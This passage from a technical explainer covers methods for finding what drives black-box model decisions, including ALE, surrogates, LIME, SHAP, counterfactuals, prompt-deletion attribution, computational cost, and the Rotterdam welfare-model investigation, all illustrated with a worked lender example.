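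ALE has its own weaknesses. Wide intervals can create impossible cases again. With one interval from 0 to 30 years, for example, the 28-year-old would again have a 30-year career. Borgonovo and colleagues built importance scores from ALE and found that extrapolation still affected the scores. Narrow intervals hold few cases each, so the curve is noisy. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared curves estimated on all 1,250 cases with curves estimated on a held-out fifth of them. For one input of an overfitted model, the variance of the partial dependence curve rose from about 0.09 to 0.11 on the smaller set, and that of the ALE curve from about 1.0 to 4.7.

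The last weakness is that ALE is still an average, and it becomes ambiguous when correlated inputs interact. If a model's output is the product of two correlated inputs, partial dependence shows no effect for either one and ALE shows a U-shaped effect for both. Apley concedes that neither result is clearly more meaningful, and advises against interpreting single-input curves on their own when interactions are strong.

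### Surrogate models and their fidelity

A global surrogate is a readable model, produced by reverse engineering, that is fitted to imitate the black box's outputs over all cases. LIME instead fits a surrogate around a single case. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms researchers generally accept as readable. Engineers also use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) that such an emulator is usually a black box itself.

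Suppose the group fits an additive formula, in which each input contributes a fixed number of points. The best one for the eight applicants is:

surrogate score = 15 + 40·I + 20·D

| Income | Debt | Real score | Surrogate score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Low | Low | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| High | High | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| High | Low | 80 | 75 | −5 |

The usual measure of fidelity for scores is R², the share of the black box's variance that the surrogate reproduces:

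R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the black box's outputs)

Here it is 1 − 25 / 525, or about 95%. Yet the surrogate gets every score wrong by 5 points and misses the interaction, because it adds 20 points for low debt at every income.

The 40 and the 20 are the partial dependence results for income and debt. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive imitation of a model when the inputs are independent. The remaining variance, 5% in this case, is then all due to interactions. The proof does not hold for correlated inputs. On 13 real datasets, other additive explanations imitated the model more closely than the summed curves did in 48% of comparisons.

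A surrogate's form limits the patterns it can represent. Suppose the group instead fits a decision tree with three leaves: 25 points for anyone with low income, 50 for high income with high debt, and 80 for high income with low debt. Its R² is about 98%, slightly better than the additive formula's, but it implies that debt doesn't affect low earners' scores. Low debt actually adds 10 points for a low earner, while the additive formula puts the effect at 20. A tree with four leaves would reproduce every score exactly. When two surrogates of similar fidelity give different effects for an input, the investigator should query the model to measure that effect instead of choosing the surrogate with the higher R².

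A surrogate that is faithful under one decision rule may not be under another. With the lender's cutoff at 45, the additive surrogate makes the same decision as the lender for all eight applicants. If the lender raised the cutoff to 52, it would refuse applicants with high income and high debt, who score 50, but the surrogate would approve them because it scores them 55. Agreement would drop to 75%, the same as for a rule that refused everybody.

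Fidelity measured on the cases used for fitting is too flattering, because a surrogate can memorise them. The investigator should measure it as follows:

1. Set aside cases before fitting, or generate new ones, and obtain the black box's output for each.
2. Run the surrogate on the same cases and compare its outputs with the black box's.
3. Report R² for scores or the percentage of matching decisions, next to the result for a trivial rule such as "refuse everybody".
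4. Break the result down by group and by distance from the cutoff. If applicants with high income and high debt made up only 5% of the population, the additive surrogate would agree with the lender's 52-point rule in 95% of cases and be wrong about every member of that group.
5. Repeat the measurement on cases in which correlated inputs vary separately.

The last step detects rules that rely on a proxy, which testing on new cases from the same population would miss. The rule "approve long-term residents, refuse newcomers" matches 80 of the lender's 100 recorded decisions, and it would match about as many of the next 100. For the eight applicants who cover every combination, it matches only four decisions, no better than chance.

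### An order of work

Palar and colleagues describe effective practice in engineering as starting with the whole system, to find general trends and the dominant inputs, and then moving to individual cases of interest. They prefer ALE to partial dependence and ICE when inputs are correlated. For someone investigating a black box with free queries, a sensible order is:

1. **Check which inputs vary together.** Cross-tabulate the inputs before running any method. Where two are nearly inseparable, shuffle them as a pair and report one result for both.
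2. **Rank the inputs by permutation importance.** Measure the change in output, and average over many shuffles because a single one can mislead by chance. Then compare the outputs for shuffled cases with those for real cases, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. If shuffling produces scores far outside the normal range, the model is probably extrapolating, and a restricted shuffle will show how much the ranking depends on that.
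3. **Draw partial dependence for the inputs that matter, and ALE too if step 1 found correlations.** Where the curves disagree, look for impossible cases first. A high importance with a flat curve is a sign that the input works through an interaction.
4. **Draw centred ICE curves.** If the lines are not parallel, colour them by each of the other important inputs in turn until one separates them, and report the effect for each group instead of the average.
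5. **Fit a surrogate last.** By this stage the investigator knows which interactions it needs to include. Measure fidelity on fresh cases, and resubmit some of those on which the surrogate and the model disagree, changing one input at a time, to find out what the surrogate has missed.

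## Explaining a single decision

The lender gives an applicant with low income and high debt a score of 20 and refuses her a loan. A global description of the model can't explain this refusal, since high income adds 40 points on average across all eight possible applicants but would add only 30 to her score. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations start from the single case. They give different answers about this applicant, mainly because they make different comparisons. LIME compares her application with altered versions of it, Shapley values compare it with a reference that the investigator chooses, and counterfactual explanations compare it with that of the most similar applicant who would get a loan.

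### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a surrogate model around one case instead of all cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make variants of the case by changing some of its inputs.
2. Submit each variant to the black box and record the output.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
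4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted outputs and read its coefficients as the explanation.

If f is the black box, g the simple formula and x the case, LIME looks for the g that minimises:

sum over variants z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any formula with more than ten inputs. The width, σ, sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the formula describes.

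With only eight possible applicants, the consumer group can submit every variant. Let the squared distance be the number of inputs changed. Without a complexity penalty, the best formula gives the refused applicant these points for each change, and none for residence:

| Width σ | Weight of a variant with one change | High income | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | +30.4 | +10.4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | +35.4 | +15.4 |
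| 2 | 0.78 | +38.8 | +18.8 |
| Very large | 1.00 | +40 | +20 |

At a width of 0.5, variants with two changes get almost no weight, so the formula shows that low debt would add about 10 points for this applicant while her income stays low. At a very large width, every variant counts equally, and LIME reproduces the global surrogate, 15 + 40·I + 20·D. Low debt now adds about twice as many points, although the model and the applicant are the same. If the group explained the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, income would get a coefficient of 1 and debt a coefficient of 0 at every width.

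With numerical inputs, the choice of neighbourhood can even reverse the sign of an input's estimated effect. The second lender in the previous section, which returns 0 for impossibly long careers, gives a 28-year-old a score of 10 with no years in work, 30 with ten years, and 0 with twenty or thirty. A line through the two nearer variants, at zero and ten years, rises by 2 points per year of work, while a line fitted to all four with equal weight falls by 0.6 points per year.

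Researchers haven't agreed on how to set the width. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width where the model is highly non-linear, but adds that a reasonable choice is difficult, if not impossible, when the model's shape is unclear. The shape is usually unclear to someone investigating a black box. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, describes one, OptiLIME, that picks the width automatically by trading off stability against fidelity. Other researchers use a fixed width, as in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which reports using 200 variants and a width of 0.1. With the distances in the lender example, a width of 0.1 would give a variant with one change a weight of less than 10⁻⁴³, so readers can't interpret a width unless the investigator also reports how they measured distance.

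When a model has too many inputs to try every variant, LIME draws variants at random, and different draws can give different explanations. Slack's slides, *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (2022), show two explanations of the same image, one from 200 variants and the other from 2,000, that disagree about which regions count for and against the model's answer. Slack suggests reporting a range for each coefficient and estimating how many variants it would take to narrow it, which is 7,634 for one image in his example. Nearby cases can also get very different coefficients, according to earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cited in *Regional Explanations* (2026). An investigator should therefore run LIME at several widths and with several random draws, and rely only on findings that hold across these runs.

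LIME can still reveal a driver that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from elsewhere. They also acknowledge that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring the formula's fidelity on the variants and showing the user the result.

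### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. When they are used to explain a model's decision, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. Each input's share is its attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, drew on earlier work that used Shapley values to explain models, and called the result SHAP.

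A coalition is a set of inputs that take the applicant's own values while the rest take the values of the reference. Suppose the reference is an approved applicant with high income and low debt, who scores 80. Residence makes no difference, which leaves four coalitions:

| Inputs set to the refused applicant's values | Resulting case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | High income, low debt | 80 |
| Income | Low income, low debt | 30 |
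| Debt | High income, high debt | 50 |
| Both | Low income, high debt | 20 |

Switching income first lowers the score by 50, from 80 to 30. Switching it after debt lowers the score by 30, from 50 to 20. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so income's value is −40. Debt lowers the score by 30 if it is switched first and by 10 if it is switched second, so its value is −20. The two values add up to the full change of −60 points.

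With n inputs, the general formula is:

attribution of input i = sum over coalitions S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in the coalition and v is the coalition's score. The factor with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always ½. The number of coalitions doubles with every added input, so most tools estimate the sum from a sample.

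Game theorists justify this formula with four fairness axioms, and no other way of dividing the total satisfies them all:

- The attributions add up to the full difference from the reference.
- Two inputs that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same amount.
- An input that never makes a difference receives nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions for the two models.

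"Fairness" here refers only to how the formula shares out a number, not to whether the lender treats people fairly. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

Lundberg and Lee also show that a weighted regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula. This method, Kernel SHAP, gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten inputs, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. They criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, whereas their own follow from the axioms. However, the investigator still has to choose which difference to divide among the inputs, because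 the axioms determine only how to divide it.

### Choosing the reference

Suppose the group compares the refused applicant with someone who has high income and high debt, and who scores 50. Switching income lowers the score by 30 in either order. Switching debt changes nothing, because both people have high debt. Income now receives −30 and debt 0. The reference makes a similar difference in other comparisons:

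| Reference | Reference score | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 80 | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| All eight applicants, averaged | 45 | −17.5 | −7.5 | −25 |

Every row is correct. The top row compares her score of 20 with that applicant's 80, and her debt is part of the reason for the difference. The applicant in the next row scored 50 and has the same debt as her, so debt can't explain why their scores differ. A zero for debt in this table therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores debt or that debt doesn't affect her score.

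The choice of reference can also reverse the ranking. If nine in ten reference applicants had low income and low debt, and the tenth had high income and low debt, income would receive −4 and debt −11. No change to her debt could get her the loan, but a reader would naturally conclude from these figures that debt was her main problem. Someone who asks why she was refused usually wants to know how she differs from people who were approved, so approved applicants make a sensible reference. An attribution reported without its reference data is incomplete.

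When the reference is a whole population with correlated inputs, there is also a choice of how to draw the missing inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three versions of SHAP. Baseline SHAP uses one reference case, as in most of the rows above. Interventional SHAP draws the missing inputs from a population, ignoring the applicant's values already fixed in the coalition. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share those values.

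The lender's records for 100 applicants with high debt illustrate the difference. Most of the long-term residents had high income, and most of the newcomers had low income. Suppose the refused applicant, who scored 20, is a newcomer. The average score is 35, so the attributions have to add up to 20 − 35 = −15.

- **Interventional.** Fixing residence leaves the average at 35, because the lender ignores it. Fixing income takes the average to 20. Income receives −15 and residence 0.
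- **Conditional.** Fixing residence means averaging over newcomers only, and they average 26. If residence comes first, it receives 26 − 35 = −9, and if it comes after income, it receives nothing. Residence therefore receives −4.5 and income −10.5.

The conditional version credits residence with almost a third of the difference, even though the lender's formula doesn't include it. The credit correctly reflects what an observer could infer about her probable score from her residence, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the lender uses. The interventional version is better for finding drivers because it always gives zero credit to an input that the model ignores. However, it sometimes tests the model on impossible cases, as free shuffling does.

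People who use SHAP may not know which version their tool computes. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but assumed that inputs were independent to make the calculation practical. Marzouk and colleagues point out that the conditional and interventional versions agree when inputs are independent but generally differ on real data, and that popular tools such as Kernel SHAP typically compute the interventional version.

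### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about how to divide up 60 points than about what would get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to her case that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, preferred this to a local formula like LIME's because the recipient doesn't need to understand anything about the model's internal logic. They find the counterfactual x′ for a case x by minimising:

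λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the original case. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to y′. For the refused applicant, let f be 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, let y′ be 1, and let d count the changed inputs:

| Change | Score | Decision | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
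| None | 20 | Refused | λ |
| Low debt | 30 | Refused | λ + 1 |
| High income | 50 | Approved | 1 |
| High income and low debt | 80 | Approved | 2 |

Once λ exceeds 1, high income alone is the best answer. The explanation "With high income, you would have been approved" is true but leaves out debt.

Debt nevertheless received an attribution of −20 when she was compared with the applicant who scores 80. The two results are consistent because debt explains part of the gap between 20 and 80, but removing it wouldn't close the much smaller gap between 20 and the cutoff. Paying off her debt would raise her score by 10 points with her present income and by 30 with a high one. The attribution is based on the average of the two, so it doesn't tell her how many points she would regain.

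### Plausible and feasible changes

The distance d has a large effect on the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what inputs would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the simplest distance led to an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Another student needed a grade average of −1.6. When the researchers adjusted the distance for how widely each input varied among students, the first student's counterfactual for the same network became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

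The search also proposed values such as −0.3 for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged doesn't show that the input was irrelevant. For example, "with high income, you would have been approved" doesn't show that the lender ignores debt.

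*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists properties that people commonly want from a counterfactual. It should change the decision, stay close to the original case and alter few inputs. It should also be feasible, which rules out making someone younger, and plausible, meaning that it resembles cases in the data. These aims often conflict. The nearest approved case may be unrealistic, while the nearest realistic one may require several changes. The closest counterfactual may also be useless to the refused applicant if she can't raise her income and no other change would work.

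Often several counterfactuals are equally good. If the lender's cutoff were 30, the refused applicant could get the loan with either high income or low debt. Both changes have a distance of 1, so the formula wouldn't favor either. With numerical inputs, there may be infinitely many approved cases. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods return quite different counterfactuals and that experiments have found no single best method. His group runs several methods and drops any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If too many remain, an automatic rule picks the one closest to an ideal point.

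*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) shows that the counterfactual with the smallest total in the formula above is the peak of a probability distribution over possible counterfactuals. A user can then look at the whole distribution and choose, for example, a counterfactual that would still work if it were carried out with small errors. Kinjo measures plausibility as a counterfactual's average distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Kinjo also deals with cases in which several models predict about equally well, since a change that works under one may fail under another. A change can also fail when a lender updates its rules. If the cutoff rose from 45 to 52, the refused applicant could raise her income as advised and be refused again with a score of 50.

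*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of counterfactual explanation and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same kind, which gives a change that is enough to alter this particular decision. In the paper's example, a program chooses an outing for a friend. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. Hot weather would have changed the answer to the beach, and a friend who liked skiing would have changed it to the mountains. But "if it hadn't been freezing, the answer would have been different" is false, because the program would still have picked the cinema on a mild day. "If the friend hadn't liked reading" fails as well, because the program would also have picked the cinema for a climber. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer while naming only facts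 of the actual case and guaranteeing that any change to those facts would alter the decision. A person who hears "you were refused because of your income" may assume that any change in income would have altered the decision.

### Anchors

*Which LIME should I trust?* lists Anchors among the variants of LIME. Anchors searches for conditions that are sufficient to keep a decision the same. It returns a rule such as "if income is low, refuse", under which the black box nearly always gives the same decision when the other inputs vary. The rule's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that match. For the eight possible applicants, "income is low" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. "Debt is high" has the same coverage but a precision of only 50%, because the lender approves half of the people with high debt. Unlike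 LIME's coefficients, a rule specifies which cases it applies to. However, its precision depends on how the investigator varies the other inputs, so the choice of neighbourhood affects Anchors too.

### Deleting parts of a prompt

A language model doesn't receive a fixed list of inputs such as income and debt. It receives a prompt, which may contain whole documents, and the investigator has to decide what counts as one input. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, mainly use sentences. Their method resembles LIME:

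1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the documents in the prompt.
2. Record the probability that the model would still produce its original response.
3. Repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a formula that gives each sentence a weight, with most weights at zero.

The formula predicts the logarithm of the odds because a probability can't go above 1 or below 0. A sentence with a weight of 2 multiplies the odds of the response by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 88%. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the prompt had 98 sentences, and 32 rounds of deletion were enough to trace the response mainly to two of them. The method can work with so few rounds because a response usually depends on a handful of sentences. It needs the probability of a particular response, but some services return only text. For a short answer such as "approve" or "refuse",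 an investigator can estimate the probability by sending each version of the prompt many times.

Deleting one sentence at a time is simpler, but it can miss information that appears twice. Suppose a loan file states an applicant's high salary in two places, and a language model approves her with 90% probability if the file contains at least one of the statements and 10% if it contains neither. Deleting either statement alone leaves the probability at 90%, so each appears irrelevant. Shapley values would give each 40 percentage points, because they include the coalitions in which the other statement is already missing. ContextCite's random deletions also remove both statements in some rounds.

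Later methods work with smaller pieces of text called tokens, the words or parts of words that language models read. *TokenShapley* (2025) attributes responses to individual tokens and notes that ContextCite is computationally demanding at that level. Measuring each token's effect by deleting it takes one run per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all of these effects with a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. But its method needs access to the model's internal calculations, and its guarantee holds only if the model's response to partial deletions is sufficiently smooth.

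Random variation in the output is another difficulty, because some Shapley axioms can fail when a model samples its answers (*llmSHAP*, 2025). If a coalition's score changes between runs, the attributions may no longer add up to the difference they are supposed to explain. The llmSHAP software can store and reuse each coalition's result, which restores consistency, but a result from a single run may be unusual, so averaging many runs for each coalition is safer.

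### What it means to remove text

Removing text from a prompt may produce an unusual input or change the meaning of what remains, whereas changing an applicant's income from low to high produces another ordinary applicant. Deleting "not" from "She has not missed a payment" reverses the sentence's meaning instead of removing the information about her payments. Deleting whole sentences causes fewer such problems, but can still leave a "therefore" or a "she" that refers to nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deletion as a design choice and mention replacing the text with a placeholder as an alternative.

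Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder is any better. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a special mask token and claims that this cancels a word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models that only predict the next token, as most chatbots do, have had no such training, and blank or padding tokens are unfamiliar to them. A mask is therefore a reasonable stand-in for missing text in some models, but it may not work in others.

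*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the distortion that such substitutes cause "missingness bias" and reports that a simple correction to the model's outputs can reduce it. A substitute can also change how the model splits the remaining text into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA. The model normally splits a 512-letter sequence into about 112 tokens, but that rose to about 253 when 100 of the letters were masked and about 446 when 300 were. A change in the output could then come from the missing letters or from the different way the rest were split.

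Even a clean deletion removes only the text, and the model may have learned the same fact in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods on language models before and after training them on some of the documents that later appeared in their prompts. The methods' rankings of passages changed considerably after training, with agreement between the old and new rankings of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the methods to detect which passages the model had already learned, the best one was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

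Trinh and colleagues count it as a failure when a passage that supports the answer gets a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the low score correct if the model would have said the same thing without the passage. For finding what drives the output, Cohen-Wang and colleagues are right, since a passage that changes nothing isn't a driver. But these scores don't measure whether the documents support an answer, because a passage can prove the answer and still score close to zero.

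An investigator testing the effect of a particular fact can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing text instead of removing it. Changing "She earns a high salary" to "She earns a low salary" leaves a normal, grammatical file, and the two versions differ only in the salary they state.

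## Why the work is slow

Finding what drives a model's decisions can take years. Some calculations need millions of queries, owners are slow to grant access, and most results require another round of analysis. Getting access can take far longer than the computation. Reporters investigating a welfare model in Rotterdam spent nearly two years obtaining the material, while their main calculations needed only minutes of computer time.

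### Counting the queries

The number of coalitions behind an exact Shapley value doubles with each added input. If the reference is a population, the investigator also has to fill in each coalition's missing inputs from every reference case in turn. With 100 reference cases and a model that answers ten queries a second, explaining one decision takes:

| Inputs | Coalitions | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
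| 3 | 8 | 800 | 80 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 121 days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 107 billion | 340 years |

Most people therefore use a random sample of coalitions. For the model with 20 inputs, a sample of 2,000 needs 200,000 queries, which take about five and a half hours instead of 121 days.

Sampling introduces error. When the reference was the applicant who scores 80, the refused applicant's income had an exact attribution of −40, the average of −50 in one order and −30 in the other. An investigator who draws the order at random 100 times and averages the results will typically be about 1 point off. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 10,000. Sampling is unnecessary with two inputs, but the same rule applies to 20.

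Repeating the analysis multiplies these figures. An investigator who tries four sets of reference cases, with ten random samples for each, needs 8 million queries, or nine days. LIME needs far fewer: at 200 variants per run, testing five kernel widths with ten random draws each takes 10,000 queries, or 17 minutes.

### Exact shortcuts for some models

Someone who can only query a model has no exact shortcut that works for every model, because the Shapley formula uses every coalition's score and an untried coalition could have any score. An exact shortcut may exist for someone who can read the model's internals. Marzouk and colleagues worked out which cases an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Going from 20 to 40 inputs multiplies the time by eight if it grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but by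 more than a million if it doubles with every input.

| Model | Baseline and interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single decision trees, and tree ensembles that output a number | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if inputs are independent, intractable if they follow a file of real cases |
| Tree ensembles that output a class | Intractable | Intractable |
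| Neural networks (the sigmoid and recurrent types studied) | Intractable | Intractable |

Assuming independent inputs doesn't help for the last two rows. For tree ensembles, the exact values are tractable when the trees' outputs add up to a score, but not when the trees vote on a yes or no. An investigator who has the choice should therefore explain the score.

TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for tree models, computes exact interventional values in polynomial time when the reference population is a dataset of cases. Marzouk and colleagues prove that this is also possible for populations described by a hidden Markov model, in which unseen states make the inputs depend on each other. Both results require access to the trees, so neither helps an outsider who can only submit applications to a lender.

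The proof for neural networks uses a problem about voting. Suppose four parties hold 26, 26, 26 and 22 of a parliament's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51. The party with 22 votes never makes a difference, because it reaches only 48 with one other party, and any two of the others have 52 without it. Checking this takes eight comparisons, one for each coalition of the other three parties, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every large parliament. Marzouk and colleagues show how to build a recurrent neural network that imitates any such vote, so that an input has a Shapley value above zero exactly when its party can make a difference. A fast way to compute the network's Shapley values would therefore solve the voting problem too, and even finding out whether one input makes any difference can be intractable.

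### Hard problems and useful answers

Many of these results show that a problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. One example is whether an applicant can get a loan by changing at most three inputs. Finding the right changes may take a long time, but checking a proposed set takes one query. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

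*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys what is known about how hard it is to find the closest counterfactual. Finding it takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, and for models that add up the outputs of many trees. Requiring the counterfactual to be plausible can make the problem NP-hard even for a perceptron, if plausibility is measured with a neural network.

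Artelt and colleagues also prove that finding an approximate answer is hard. An approximation algorithm guarantees a result within some factor of the best one, such as a total no more than twice the minimum in Wachter and colleagues' formula. If the common belief about NP is right, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs. Continuous inputs, such as income in dollars, remain largely unexplored.

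These worst-case results rule out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every model of a given type, but the lender's model may be much easier. Suppose it has 30 yes-or-no inputs. Searching all the combinations would take more than three years, but trying every change to one input, then to two, then to three, takes 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,525 queries, or under eight minutes. If any of these changes gets the loan approved, the first that does is a closest counterfactual, measured by the number of inputs changed. If none does, the applicant would have to change at least four things, and an explanation that long might be of little use to her.

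Artelt and colleagues accept that approximate methods often give useful explanations, and suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. For example, the explanation "With high income, you would have been approved" is true whether or not a smaller change would also have worked. They conclude that some types of model may be unsuitable for applications that require the closest counterfactual.

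### Faster approximations

Language model prompts make the counting problem worse, because a long document contains hundreds of sentences. Sparse methods reduce the work by assuming that only a few inputs and interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) extends an earlier sparse method, SPEX, by also assuming that when several inputs to a language model interact, smaller groups of them often interact too. A search can therefore start with single inputs and pairs, and look for larger groups only where it has already found an effect.

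ProxySPEX masks different parts of the input, records the model's outputs, fits an ensemble of decision trees to them and extracts the important interactions from the trees. In experiments on four datasets, it used a tenth as many queries as SPEX. It also reproduced the language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part of the input a single score and ignore interactions.

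The trees only approximate the model, so an investigator still has to check how closely they match it. The assumption about smaller groups can also fail. For example, a model might approve applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. If half the applicants meet each condition, independently of the other, neither condition has any effect on average, even though the two together determine every decision. A search that starts with single inputs could miss their combined effect.

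Another approach is to train a second model to predict the attributions. Each new explanation then takes almost no time, but the second model adds errors and training it takes many queries. This makes much more sense for a company that has to explain thousands of decisions than for an applicant who wants to understand one.

### Two years to obtain a model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model had 315 inputs and consisted of 500 decision trees. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* published their study of it in March 2023. The reporters' own accounts give a fairly complete timetable:

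| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Obtaining code, documents, model and data | Nearly two years, to autumn 2022 |
| The dispute over the model file, within that period | About a year |
| Testing, outside review and writing | Five to six months, to March 2023 |
| The city's reply, within that period | Three weeks |

Rotterdam was the most open of the dozens of cities the newsroom contacted. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that the city's first response included the source code, the list of inputs with their relative importance, evaluations of the model and a handbook for data scientists. But the response left out the trained model file, without which nobody outside the city could calculate a score.

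Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes the dispute that followed. The city argued that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The reporters replied that people can hardly change most of the characteristics the model used, such as age, its most influential input. Officials discussed letting the reporters train a similar model on artificial data, or run tests on an isolated computer in the city's basement, but backed out each time agreement seemed close. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the reporters' appeal, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, the city agreed to release the file.

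Officials still refused to hand over the training data. Instead they sent charts of how each input was distributed, and the reporters found the data in the charts' source code, where officials had left it by accident. The data didn't include names or the results of past fraud investigations, so the reporters could test what raised a person's score, but not whether the model was more accurate for some groups than for others. They also admit they lost months because their early requests were poorly phrased.

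### Why the tests took months

To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. Their figures imply a file of about 12,700 people, so two copies for each of the 315 inputs come to about 8 million scores. Each score takes at most 4,500 simple comparisons (500 trees with up to nine each), and an ordinary computer can do the whole job in minutes. Inputs with many values needed more copies, but not enough to make the job slow.

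Preparing the copies took human judgement. Some inputs can't sensibly change alone. For example, a person listed as having no children can't have two, so the reporters changed both inputs together. They found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the source code and examining the data. The number of days lived at an address can take thousands of values, so they tested only 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Many recipients had the code 0 for their language, and Rotterdam admitted it didn't know what this meant.

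The first result for an input often needed a second analysis. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high-risk cases as in the data overall. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, the factor fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. For gender, the second analysis showed a larger difference. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, because other differences between men and women had hidden part of the effect.

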